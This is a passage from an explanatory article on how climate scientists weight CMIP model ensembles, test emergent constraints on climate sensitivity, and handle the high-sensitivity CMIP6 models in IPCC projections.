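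The tests also show that choosing models that match the past well may not improve projections. Herger and colleagues, whose results Abramowitz and colleagues review, chose subsets of models that best reproduced either average temperatures or temperature trends since 1956. In perfect-model tests, the choice based on averages improved projections for this century, but the one based on trends did not. They also found that picking models by performance while ignoring dependence can do worse than picking them at random. Yet *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, a study of CMIP6, found that weights based on the global trend in 1970–2014 and on independence performed well. The studies used different ensembles and methods, and CMIP6 has a wider range of climate sensitivity, which may make past warming a better guide to which models will warm most. Anyone who uses weights therefore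 has to test them for the particular quantity, region and ensemble.

A perfect-model test can expose bad weights, but it can't show that weights are right for the Earth, because the model standing in for the Earth shares errors with the others. In almost every such test, that model's Pacific contrast would grow too little, so a weighting method could pass and still project the effects of the real Pacific poorly.

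### Where the truth arrives every week

Knutti and colleagues explain why it rarely works to weight climate models with data up to, say, 1990 and then check the projection for 2020. The early records are short and poor, 30 years is often too short for a clear response to emerge from internal variability, and modellers have already used the later data during development. There is also only one outcome to check.

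Epidemiologists had far more outcomes to check forecasts against during the pandemic. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths and cases from dozens of research teams in a shared format and combined them. The Hub's organisers later compared the forecasts of deaths with actual deaths. Accuracy varied greatly between models and over time, and the combined forecast was more consistently accurate than the individual ones. The organisers had begun with a plain average but soon switched to the median, because one extreme forecast can change an average a lot.

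They also tested weights based on recent performance. These could help when some teams had a stable record of good forecasts, which was more common for deaths than for cases. The best teams at forecasting cases often changed from month to month, so an equally weighted median was safer. Equal weighting thus performed well even where forecasters could update the weights every week, and climate scientists have much less evidence on which to base weights.

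The Hub's combined case forecasts were often badly wrong, with ranges that were too narrow, when a wave was about to begin or peak. Many models missed the same turn, and combining them did not correct the error. Forecasting cases a few weeks ahead differs from projecting climate, and climate models rest on much better-established physics. But climate projections always concern conditions that depart from the recent past, and the Hub's errors occurred in such conditions.

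### Selecting, weighting or leaving the votes equal

For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend "institutional democracy", which uses one model from each institution. They also recommend removing near-copies from different institutions, and allow a second model from the same institution if it is truly different. This method is easy to use and worked about as well as more elaborate ones for CMIP5, but it has probably become less effective as institutions borrow more from each other. In Kuma and colleagues' draft, weighting by code brought the feedbacks of CMIP5 and CMIP6 closer together, while weighting by institution pushed them further apart. This suggests that a model's institution is now a poor indicator of where its code came from, although closer agreement between the two phases does not prove that the weights are right.

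The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium selects models by ancestry for its Canadian projections. Its initial set of 16 covers most of the families in the code tree, although about half the set comes from the two largest. Those two families have the widest spread of sensitivities, so cutting them to one model each would lose real differences between models.

Statisticians have also combined models when there is almost nothing to compare them with. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) combines nine teams' estimates of how much CO2 the land and ocean absorb and release, which is very hard to measure directly. For each region and season, it gives less weight to teams whose results vary more around the consensus. This produces the most precise average possible if the teams' errors are independent. But teams that share a method can create a false consensus, so that a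 team that is right gets too little weight. The formulas can allow for this only if the analyst already knows which teams depend on each other.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles* (Harris and Sriver, 2024) bases the width of future ranges on past prediction errors rather than on the spread between models. It trains a statistical method to predict observations from the whole ensemble, then measures the method's errors on past data kept out of the training. In perfect-model tests, where a model's output stands in for observations, these ranges were more reliable than the models' spread. Their statistical guarantee requires the relation between models and reality to stay roughly the same over time. This is uncertain for a much warmer climate, and perfect-model tests can only partly resolve the uncertainty.

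Recent work has made weighting more automatic, but it still requires judgement. *Regional climate projections using a deep-learning-based model-ranking and downscaling framework* (2025) ranks CMIP6 models for each European climate zone and season. A neural network sets the importance of each performance measure, and models rank higher the closer they come to a hypothetical model with the best score on every measure. Because the ranking is based on performance, two near-copies of a good model would both rank near the top.

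Jiang and colleagues weighted 37 CMIP6 models in August 2026 to estimate how much the planet warms for each tonne of CO2 emitted. They object to the IPCC's estimate because it depends on expert judgement, which is hard to check statistically. They instead use Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the right one of the set, given the observed temperatures. Their central estimate is higher than the IPCC's and their range is narrower. They report that the method was well calibrated when tested on data kept out of the calculation.

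That narrower range deserves some caution. The observations cover only 2016–2024, nine years that ended with record warmth after an El Niño, so chance may have favoured the models that warm fastest. Jiang and colleagues group repeated runs of the same model so that a model with many runs doesn't get extra weight. But they treat models with different names as separate, even though six of the 37 belong to the Hadley Centre's family in Kuma and colleagues' tree. A formula makes the choices easier to inspect than expert judgement does, but someone still has to choose the period and decide what counts as one model.

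The 2021 IPCC report used observations to adjust its ranges for global temperature, ocean heat uptake and sea level, but *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a paper on testing climate models, finds no consensus on how to do this more broadly. Rainfall, winds and extremes remain especially difficult. Part of the resistance to weighting models is political, since some scientists consider it inappropriate for an international assessment to drop a model. There is also a good statistical reason for caution, because weighting models aggressively on an irrelevant measure can give worse results than weighting them equally.

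Knutti and colleagues accept equal weights when nobody knows which observations matter, but object to them when a model is clearly unfit or the ensemble contains many duplicate models. They ask anyone who uses weights to also publish the unweighted result, explain the physical reason for each measure, and repeat the calculation with other datasets and periods. Abramowitz and colleagues would go further and keep several weighted ensembles, each tuned to a different measure. If the models that best reproduce average temperature and those that best reproduce heavy rain give different projections, users should see both, because a single set of weights would hide the disagreement.

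## Narrowing the range with emergent constraints

An emergent constraint is a relation across models between a measurable feature of today's climate and a future response. Researchers combine this relation with an observation of the feature to narrow the range of the response, instead of weighting whole models. Suppose that the models whose clouds thin most in warm years also warm most when CO2 doubles. Satellites can measure how much real clouds thin in warm years, and researchers can use that measurement to judge which climate sensitivities are realistic. The relation is called "emergent" because it appears only when many models are compared.

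The method has four steps:

1. Choose an observable quantity, $x$, and a future response, $y$, and calculate both for every model.
2. Plot each model as a point and fit a straight line.
3. Measure $x$ in the real world.
4. Find that value on the line, read off the matching $y$, and calculate the uncertainty.

### The calculation, with invented numbers

Take six imaginary models:

| Imaginary model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
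|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$: sunlight reflection that clouds lose per °C of ocean warming (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $y$: climate sensitivity (°C) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The best-fitting line is $\hat{y} = 1.6 + 0.5x$. If satellites give $x_0 = 2$, the best estimate of the sensitivity is 2.6 °C, well below the models' average of 3.35 °C.

This estimate is uncertain because the models scatter around the line and because the satellite measurement has an error of its own. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, give the standard formulas for the scatter. With $M$ models,

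$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_m (y_m-\hat{y}_m)^2, \qquad \sigma_{\text{fit}}^2 = s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{M}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})^2}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is 0.09. The 1 in the bracket represents the scatter of a single case around the line, and the other two terms represent uncertainty in the line's height and slope. The last term grows as the observation moves away from the middle of the models.

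Now suppose the satellite measurement has a standard error of 0.6. An error of that size moves the estimate by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 °C. The total variance is

$$0.09\left(1+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{2.25}{17.5}\right) + 0.3^2 = 0.117 + 0.090 = 0.207$$

The standard error is therefore 0.45 °C, and the 66% range is 2.2 to 3.0 °C. Weighting the six models equally would have given about 2.4 to 4.3 °C. Even a perfect measurement would leave an uncertainty of 0.33 °C either side because of the scatter. Doubling the measurement uncertainty would widen the range to 0.66 °C either side.

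The calculation treats the Earth as one more point scattered around the same line as the models, with no term for the possibility that the Earth follows a different line. Daniel Williamson and Philip Sansom extended the statistics to allow for this in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019), but someone still has to judge how different the Earth might be.

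### Snow, where the method works

When snow melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which warms the air and melts more snow. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, found that the strength of this feedback over northern land differed threefold among 17 models. Most of the models agreed to within 10% on how much a darker surface darkens the planet as seen from space, but they differed on how much the surface darkens for each degree of warming.

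Snow also retreats every spring, and that retreat can be measured. For each model, Hall and Qu divided the drop in the land's reflectivity from April to May by the rise in temperature between those months. They compared the result with the same ratio for the change in April conditions between the 20th and 22nd centuries. The seasonal ratio accounted for 92% of the differences between models in the long-term ratio. The line relating the two ratios had a slope of nearly one, so a model's seasonal ratio was also a good estimate of its long-term ratio.

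A formula in a review of the whole method, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* by Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), helps to explain why. Take a simple system that needs a time $\tau$ to adjust to a change in temperature. Its long-run response per degree is

$$\xi = \frac{a_v}{a_z}\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}$$

where $a_v$ is the size of the seasonal swing in the system, $a_z$ is the size of the swing in temperature, and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ per year. If snow adjusts in 18 days, the square root is about 1.05, and the seasonal ratio is only 5% too small. If a forest's carbon store takes ten years to adjust, the square root is 63. The seasons then say little about the long-run response unless the researcher also knows $\tau$.

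Hall and Qu compared the models with nearly 20 years of satellite data. Three models came very close to the observed range, while the feedback was too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The satellite data are imperfect because total reflectivity is inferred from a single visible channel. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellites overstated the spring darkening by a factor of two.

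The relation has held in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The constraint identifies models with an unrealistic snow feedback, and Hall and Qu hoped that modellers could easily correct the errors, which seemed to come partly from the brightness assigned to deep snow. Yet according to the review, later models still showed a nearly threefold spread. The constraint also covers only one feedback in one part of the world, so it cannot determine the climate sensitivity of the whole planet.

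### Climate sensitivity from temperature fluctuations

In *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability* (2018), Cox, Huntingford and Williamson tried to constrain global sensitivity directly. They reasoned that a planet that loses little extra heat as it warms recovers slowly from a random warm year, so its temperature fluctuates more. Such a planet also warms more when CO2 doubles.

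They started from a model that treats the planet as one box:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - |\lambda|\,T$$

$T$ is the departure from normal temperature, $C$ is the heat capacity, $|\lambda|$ is the extra heat lost per degree, and $Q$ is a random disturbance from the weather with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. In this model the variance of temperature is $\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_Q^2/(2|\lambda|C)$, and the correlation between one year and the next is $\alpha = e^{-|\lambda|/C}$. Cox and colleagues combined the two into a measure of variability:

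$$\Psi = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln\alpha}} = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{2}\,|\lambda|}$$

The heat capacity cancels out. Climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled CO2, $F_{2\times}$, divided by $|\lambda|$, so

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{F_{2\times}}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi$$

If $F_{2\times}/\sigma_Q$ is roughly the same in every model, sensitivity should rise in proportion to $\Psi$, which anyone can calculate from temperature records.

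Cox and colleagues calculated $\Psi$ for 16 CMIP5 models, one from each centre, over 1880–2016. They removed the warming trend by subtracting a straight line from the temperatures in each 55-year window. The correlation between $\Psi$ and sensitivity was 0.77, and the slope was 12.1, close to the theoretical value of 12.2. The observed $\Psi$ implied a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C and a less than 1% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The IPCC's "likely" range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

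The 55-year window gave the narrowest range of any width the three researchers tried. All three later co-wrote the 2020 review, in which they warn against adjusting such choices until a result looks significant. But the central estimate hardly depended on the width, and the slope at 55 years matched the theory.

Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018) raised the main objection in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*. The theory applies to random fluctuations, but subtracting a straight-line trend does not remove the effects of volcanic eruptions or of the faster rise in greenhouse gases after 1950. They therefore repeated the analysis with control runs, in which the forcing never changes. The relation still held but gave a sensitivity of 4.0 °C, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 5.4 °C instead of the original 1.6 to 4.0 °C. When they cut the control runs into random pieces as long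 as the historical record, only about 7% of the samples gave a correlation as strong as the original 0.77. With six more models in the historical analysis, $\Psi$ explained 42% of the differences in sensitivity, down from 59%.

In *Cox et al. reply*, Cox, Williamson and colleagues (2018) conceded that some forced signal remained but argued that it helps. If all models experience the same eruption, the more sensitive ones respond more strongly, so $\Psi$ still ranks them correctly. This explains why the correlation is stronger in historical runs. But Cox and colleagues had turned to fluctuations because uncertain aerosol forcing affects estimates from past warming. If the constraint depends partly on forced changes, errors in the assumed forcing can affect it too.

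Other critics doubted that a one-box model could represent a planet with a deep ocean. Annan and colleagues found in 2020 that the relation does not stay linear when a deep ocean is added. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, answer that it stays nearly linear, and that $\Psi$ mostly reflects changes over a few years, which a one-box model captures well.

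The relation then failed in CMIP6. Schlund and colleagues found that $\Psi$ explained 31% of the differences in sensitivity among CMIP5 models but only 1% among CMIP6 models. Williamson, Cox and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption that $\sigma_Q$ is unrelated to sensitivity. The correlation between the two was −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6, so more sensitive CMIP6 models tended to have weaker random disturbances. When they divided $\Psi$ by $\sigma_Q$, they found a strong relation in both sets of models. They take this as support for the theory, but could not produce a new constraint because nobody knows how to measure $\sigma_Q$ accurately for the real planet.

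Their support for the theory is weaker than it looks. They calculated each model's $\sigma_Q$ by rearranging the formula for the variance of temperature, which contains $|\lambda|$. Dividing $\Psi$ by the result gives

$$\frac{\Psi}{\sigma_Q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{-2\,|\lambda|\,C\ln\alpha}}$$

The size of the fluctuations no longer appears, and $|\lambda|$, which largely determines a model's sensitivity, is now on both axes of the graph, so some correlation is built in. The researchers' separate simulations with one-box and two-box models are better evidence, because they reproduced the drop in correlation from CMIP5 to CMIP6 reasonably well.

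### How many constraints survive

A model produces thousands of quantities, and an ensemble has only a few dozen models, so some quantities will correlate with climate sensitivity by chance. Peter Caldwell and colleagues showed this in 2014 with statistical tests on predictors found by automated searches. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues illustrate the problem with imaginary models that each output 100 random numbers, which gives 4,950 pairs of quantities to compare. With five such models, about 1,900 pairs would have a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, by chance, and with 30 models about 24 pairs still would.

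A plausible mechanism gives some protection against chance correlations, provided that someone checks it. In *Evaluating Emergent Constraints for Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017) examined 19 published constraints. They split each correlation into contributions from different processes and regions to see whether it came from the sources the original researchers had proposed. Only four constraints proved credible, and six had no testable explanation. Caldwell and colleagues also tested five constraints from older models on CMIP5, and one passed.

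CMIP6 allowed a larger test, in which Schlund and colleagues applied 11 published constraints to both generations of models. All 11 predate the CMIP6 results, and all but the one based on $\Psi$ involve clouds directly or indirectly. The table shows six of them, with 66% ranges. $R^2$ is the share of the differences in sensitivity that the observable explains.

| Observable | $R^2$ in CMIP5 | $R^2$ in CMIP6 | Sensitivity from CMIP5 (°C) | Sensitivity from CMIP6 (°C) |
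|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in tropical low-cloud reflection with sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 1.1 |
| Temperature variability ($\Psi$) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.1 |
| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 0.41 | 0.16 | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.1 |
| Excess rain in the south-eastern tropical Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 1.0 |
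| Seasonal change in subtropical low cloud with sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 0.7 |

Eight of the 11 relations were statistically significant at the 5% level in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6, where the ranges were 51% wider on average. Five is still far more than chance would produce, so some of these relations contain real information, though less than the original papers suggested.

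The best estimates also rose by 12% on average, although the observations were the same. Many CMIP6 models had a higher sensitivity without a matching change in $x$, so the fitted lines moved up. The result of an emergent constraint depends heavily on which models are available, so it is not simply a measurement of the Earth.

The last row of the table shows how much these results can depend on the choice of models. The constraint on subtropical low cloud looked useless in CMIP5 only because Schlund and colleagues had added 11 models that the original study did not use. With nearly the original set, $R^2$ was 0.38. Nobody had predicted that this constraint would then do better in CMIP6 than any other.

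Luck probably explains some of the failures, but the models had changed too. In CMIP5, most of the disagreement about sensitivity came from low clouds over the subtropical oceans, so anything related to those clouds predicted sensitivity. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean added to the disagreement. Schlund and colleagues therefore suggest treating a cloud constraint as information about that cloud process rather than climate sensitivity as a whole. Hall and Qu's successful snow constraint fits this advice, because it used the snow feedback in spring to predict the same feedback in the future.

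### Errors that every model shares

A relation can be strong and have a clear mechanism but still mislead if all the models simplify the same process in the same way. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, base this point on perturbed-physics ensembles. Constraints are easy to find in these ensembles because all the runs come from one model, and the same few parameters control both today's climate and the future response. In one large ensemble of this kind, researchers found statistically robust relations between present climate and sensitivity, but these relations gave inaccurate predictions for the CMIP models, which have different structures.

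Researchers can use CMIP to expose false relations in a single model, but they have no wider set of models to check CMIP itself against. Sanderson and colleagues argue that a tight relation may even be a warning sign, since it can mean the models represent a process in too few ways. Suppose every model had a single-layer ocean. Recent warming might then predict future warming very precisely, but adding a deep layer could break the relation.

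Errors that cancel can also put the observation at the wrong point on the line. Many models underestimate how much rain evaporates from wet leaves, and a modelling group may compensate by letting plants release too much water from the soil. If a constraint uses the water released by plants as $x$, an accurate measurement of $x$ will then give the wrong $y$.

Shared code among models makes a relation look more certain than it is. A correlation of 0.6 across 24 independent models would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. If the 24 are equivalent to only eight independent models, as one estimate for CMIP3 suggested, it would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Schlund and colleagues acknowledge that they treated all models as independent, as most studies of this kind do.

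Constraints that predict a future trend from the same trend in the past depend less on how models represent each process, because an error in the response tends to persist. A constraint that uses recent warming to predict warming under steadily rising CO2 gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6. It can still fail if most models had the wrong forcing, or if the real pattern of ocean warming changes in a way the models do not simulate. The second possibility is a serious concern because of the mismatch in the tropical Pacific.

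### When to accept a constraint

The record of failures suggests four conditions:

- The researchers state the mechanism before they look for the correlation, and preferably predict the slope as well.
- The relation survives in models that nobody used to find it, and does not depend on a handful of them.
- The observed value lies well within the models' range, and its error is small compared with that range.
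- The result agrees with constraints that rely on different processes and data.

No single condition is enough to trust an emergent constraint. Cox and colleagues' constraint had a better theory behind it than most but failed on new models. Even when a constraint holds in new models, the evidence is weaker if those models inherited the relevant code from older ones. Agreement between constraints can also mislead if they are not independent, and Caldwell and colleagues found that several of their 19 constraints were closely related. Bretherton and Caldwell (cited by Schlund and colleagues) combined several constraints statistically in 2020 and got a narrower range, but the result depends on how independent the constraints are assumed to be.

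Recent work has concentrated on theory. *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (2026) covers constraints that use changes over time, such as trends and fluctuations, rather than average conditions. It derives them from linear response theory, the mathematics of how a system reacts to a small push, and shows that the usual constraints are special cases of a broader class. Researchers could use such a theory to decide in advance which relations to expect, but it would not reveal a process that all the models lack.

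*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026), a paper on fast statistical imitations of climate models, lists constraints that use seasonal changes as a stand-in for climate change. They cover snow, clouds, the yearly rise and fall of CO2, and climate sensitivity. The paper justifies the approach because the same physical processes govern seasonal and long-term changes. This reasoning is good for snow but weaker for climate sensitivity, since the deep ocean takes centuries to respond and barely changes with the seasons.

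CMIP7 will provide another set of new models for testing relations that researchers have already published. But modelling groups have read the same papers, and if they tune their models to match a well-known observable, the models will differ too little in $x$ to show whether the relation still holds.

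## Handling the CMIP6 models with high climate sensitivity

When groups began publishing CMIP6 results in 2019, about a third of the new models had a higher climate sensitivity than any model in CMIP5. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, compared the two generations using the abrupt-quadrupling run:

| | CMIP5 (28 models) | CMIP6 (27 models) |
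|---|---|---|
| Range of climate sensitivity | 2.1 to 4.7 °C | 1.8 to 5.6 °C |
| Average | 3.3 °C | 3.9 °C |

Ten of the 27 CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C, the top of the range that most climate scientists had accepted since 1979. The share stayed about the same as more results arrived. E&E News' *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting* gives a later count of at least 14 out of about 40.

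The higher average could be partly due to chance in which models took part. Zelinka and colleagues averaged the models from each centre before testing for this, which left 17 results for CMIP5 and 19 for CMIP6. In that test, the wider spread was statistically significant, but the higher average was not. Flynn and Mauritsen, in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution*, used slightly different sets of models and concluded that random sampling does not explain the shift. Even if the shift were due to chance, anyone who weighted the models equally would now project more warming than before.

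### How better clouds raised the sensitivity

Zelinka and colleagues traced most of the increase in climate sensitivity to low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. When the planet warms, these clouds reflect less sunlight in CMIP6 models than in CMIP5 models.

The high sensitivity of some CMIP6 models probably comes from a correction to how they simulate clouds. Many clouds over the Southern Ocean are colder than 0 °C but contain liquid droplets as well as ice. As the air warms, liquid replaces some of the ice. Ice tends to fall out of a cloud, so a cloud with more liquid lasts longer, holds more water and reflects more sunlight, which offsets part of the warming. Satellite and field measurements showed that many older models had too much ice in these clouds, and several groups fixed the error. Their clouds now look more realistic under present conditions, but because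 they are already mostly liquid, they have little ice left to lose, so the offset is weaker and the models warm more.

A small change of this kind can have a large effect, because climate sensitivity is the forcing divided by $|\lambda|$, the extra heat lost per degree. With a forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre:

- if $|\lambda|$ is 1.3, the sensitivity is 3.0 °C
- if $|\lambda|$ is 1.0, the sensitivity is 3.9 °C
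- if $|\lambda|$ is 0.7, the sensitivity is 5.6 °C

The second reduction is no bigger than the first but adds almost twice as much warming. In CMIP5, the models with the weakest heat loss also had the weakest forcing, which limited their sensitivity. In CMIP6, the models with the weakest heat loss had about average forcing, which gave them the highest sensitivities.

Zelinka and colleagues call the ice explanation plausible, but note that it need not apply to every model and leave open whether the real climate sensitivity is high. More realistic clouds are a reason to take the new models seriously, but the old cloud error may have been cancelling another that remains. If so, correcting the clouds made the models' projections worse.

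### Recent warming and the last ice age

The full temperature record since 1850 doesn't distinguish well between models with high and low sensitivity. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 IPCC report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues show that models with sensitivities above 5 °C and models with sensitivities below 2 °C can both match the total warming. The high-sensitivity models presumably do so partly because strong cooling from aerosols offsets their warming from greenhouse gases. In several of them, the surface and the ocean warm at the wrong times as a result.

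Warming since the 1970s is a better test because aerosols have had less influence on the trend. Forster and colleagues compared 2005–2014 with 1975–1984 and found that the high-sensitivity models generally warmed too much, while the low-sensitivity ones mostly did better. But the cool eastern Pacific may have held back observed warming for a few decades. Zelinka and colleagues add that the Southern Ocean carries heat down efficiently, so extra sunlight absorbed there may take a long time to warm the surface. A model can therefore match recent warming and still have a very high sensitivity.

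NCAR's CESM2 reproduced the observed warming closely, but its climate sensitivity was 5.3 °C, compared with 3 to 4 °C in its predecessors, according to *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2*. Its developers tested it on the coldest part of the last ice age. NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation* describes how they lowered greenhouse gas concentrations, added the ice sheets and ran the model for 500 years.

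The simulated planet cooled by more than 11 °C. Chemical traces in sediments suggest that the real cooling was about 6 °C, the estimate NCAR used for comparison. The previous version of the model had also simulated much less cooling. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, attributed the excess cooling to the way clouds respond to temperature in the new atmosphere model. They concluded that CESM2 and other models with a similar sensitivity probably project too much warming.

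The error is so large that it is strong evidence against CESM2, but it is weaker evidence against the other models, which may be sensitive for different reasons. Forster and colleagues compared models with evidence from three past climates, the ice age and two warm periods. The few high-sensitivity models tested simulated temperatures outside the range inferred from the evidence, and the one low-sensitivity model was outside the range or at its edge. CMIP does not require these experiments, and most of the high-sensitivity models had not been used to run them.

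### Estimating sensitivity without counting models

While the CMIP6 results were coming in, 25 scientists were finishing a review that had begun with a workshop at a German castle in 2015. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, asked which sensitivities would fit three bodies of evidence:

- **Processes:** satellite data, theory and fine-scale simulations of how clouds, water vapour, ice and other feedbacks respond to warming.
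- **The historical record:** the warming since the 19th century, the forcing that caused it and the heat stored in the ocean.
- **Past climates:** the ice age and warm periods in the distant past.

They combined these with Bayes' rule. For each possible sensitivity $S$, they multiplied its starting probability by the probability of each body of evidence if $S$ were true:

$$P(S\mid E) \propto P(S)\;P(E_{\text{process}}\mid S)\;P(E_{\text{record}}\mid S)\;P(E_{\text{past}}\mid S)$$

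A simplified version with the first two shows how this works. The review summarises the process evidence as $\lambda = -1.30 \pm 0.44$ and the historical record as roughly $-1.07 \pm 0.55$. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-1.30/0.44^2 - 1.07/0.55^2}{1/0.44^2+1/0.55^2} = -1.21, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.44^2+1/0.55^2}} = 0.34$$

With a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, the process evidence alone implies a sensitivity of 2.3 to 4.7 °C, and the historical record alone implies 2.5 to 7.7 °C. Together they give 2.6 to 4.6 °C. The historical record raises the bottom of the range but barely lowers the top, because nobody knows how much the feedbacks will change as the pattern of ocean warming changes.

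Past climates do more to limit the top. Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation gave a central value of 3.1 °C, and they repeated it without each body of evidence to see how much the answer depended on it:

| Evidence used | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
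| Without past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All three, but every sensitivity equally probable at the start | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

The last row differs because the main calculation starts by treating all values of each feedback as equally probable, which makes very high sensitivities improbable from the outset. Sherwood and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that the alternative assumes, before considering any evidence, that feedbacks offset each other. They still allow for the alternative, and give 2.3 to 4.5 °C as the widest 66% range that reasonable assumptions would produce.

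They deliberately did not use the models' own sensitivities as evidence, but they did use models to interpret observations, for example to estimate how much the pattern of ocean warming has held back global warming so far. An error in that interpretation would affect the process evidence and the historical record in the same direction. When they allowed for such a shared error and left out evidence from past climates, the 90% range widened only from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. This is reassuring if they judged the size of the error correctly, but the error could be larger because models simulate recent trends in the tropical Pacific so badly.

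### How the IPCC set its range and its projections

In IPCC reports up to 2001, the models' sensitivities were the main evidence about the real climate's sensitivity. Forster and colleagues excluded this evidence in 2021, mainly because each of their other lines of evidence already used models in some way, so including it would have counted the same information twice. They also pointed out that models share code, that groups may discard versions with unwelcome results, and that decades of development had not brought the models' sensitivities closer together.

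The chapter used the same three bodies of evidence as Sherwood and colleagues, plus emergent constraints based on global temperature, but did not run a formal calculation of its own. It first set the best estimate at 3 °C and the "very likely" range at 2 to 5 °C, to the nearest half degree. It then placed the limits of the "likely" range about halfway between the best estimate and the outer limits, which gave 2.5 to 4 °C. It gave the upper limit of 5 °C only medium confidence because it could not rule out higher values.

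This procedure is easy to follow but less precise than it looks from the numbers. The four lines of evidence gave quite different upper limits, and some of the emergent constraints used the same temperature record as the historical evidence. Still, Sherwood and colleagues published almost the same range, which they calculated without emergent constraints.

The IPCC then needed projections that agreed with its own estimate of sensitivity. According to the IPCC's *Future Global Climate* chapter, its authors built them from two halves:

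1. They took three published methods that adjust CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming, and averaged their results.
2. They ran an emulator, here a simple two-layer climate model, with the assessed sensitivity. They also matched it to the assessed transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment CO2 doubles in the 1% run (1.8 °C, very likely 1.2 to 2.4 °C).
3. They averaged the two halves, doing so separately for the central estimate and for each end of the range.

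Both halves draw on the observed warming, so treating them as independent evidence would have made the range too narrow. Averaging the ends of the ranges avoided this. For the middle scenario, the result was 1.8 °C of warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100, with a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.6 °C.

These projections are cooler than the plain average of the CMIP6 models. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists, puts the difference in 2100 at 0.2 to 0.7 °C, depending on the scenario, or 15 to 29% less warming from 2015–2020 onwards. But the IPCC method projects only global temperature and sea level. Someone studying floods in one river basin still needs daily rainfall from the full models, including those that warm too much.

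### Dropping models, weighting them or using warming levels

Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, who wrote the guest article, proposed simple remedies in a 2022 comment in *Nature*. They worried that researchers would keep averaging all the models out of habit and overstate future damage. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* gives the example of a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after warming of about 5 °C by 2100 and 18 °C by 2300.

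The easiest remedy is to drop models whose sensitivity conflicts with other evidence. Hausfather and colleagues recommend keeping those with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, the IPCC's "likely" range. This removes about 40% of the models, including some that warm too little, and the average of the rest closely follows the IPCC's global projection. Selecting by climate sensitivity works similarly but removes 60% of them. The rule gives everyone the same list, and the remaining models still provide data on rainfall, wind and daily extremes.

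Weighting retains more information. A model that warms too fast can keep some influence, and the analyst can choose measures that suit the region. Weighting takes much more work and skill, though, and two teams that choose different weights may get results that are hard to compare.

A third approach avoids the question of sensitivity by reporting what happens at a given level of global warming instead of in a given year. Suppose a sensitive model reaches 2 °C in 2040 and a less sensitive one reaches it in 2055. The analyst compares the models' rainfall over the 20 years around each date. Both periods represent a world that is 2 °C warmer, so the analyst can use the whole ensemble. The IPCC relied heavily on this method in 2021.

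A city planning a reservoir also needs to know when warming will reach 2 °C, which has to come from a separate projection such as the IPCC's. The method assumes that the climate at 2 °C of warming is much the same however fast the planet warms. This is reasonable for many measures of heat and rainfall, but less so where aerosols differ or where part of the climate lags behind surface warming, as the deep ocean does.

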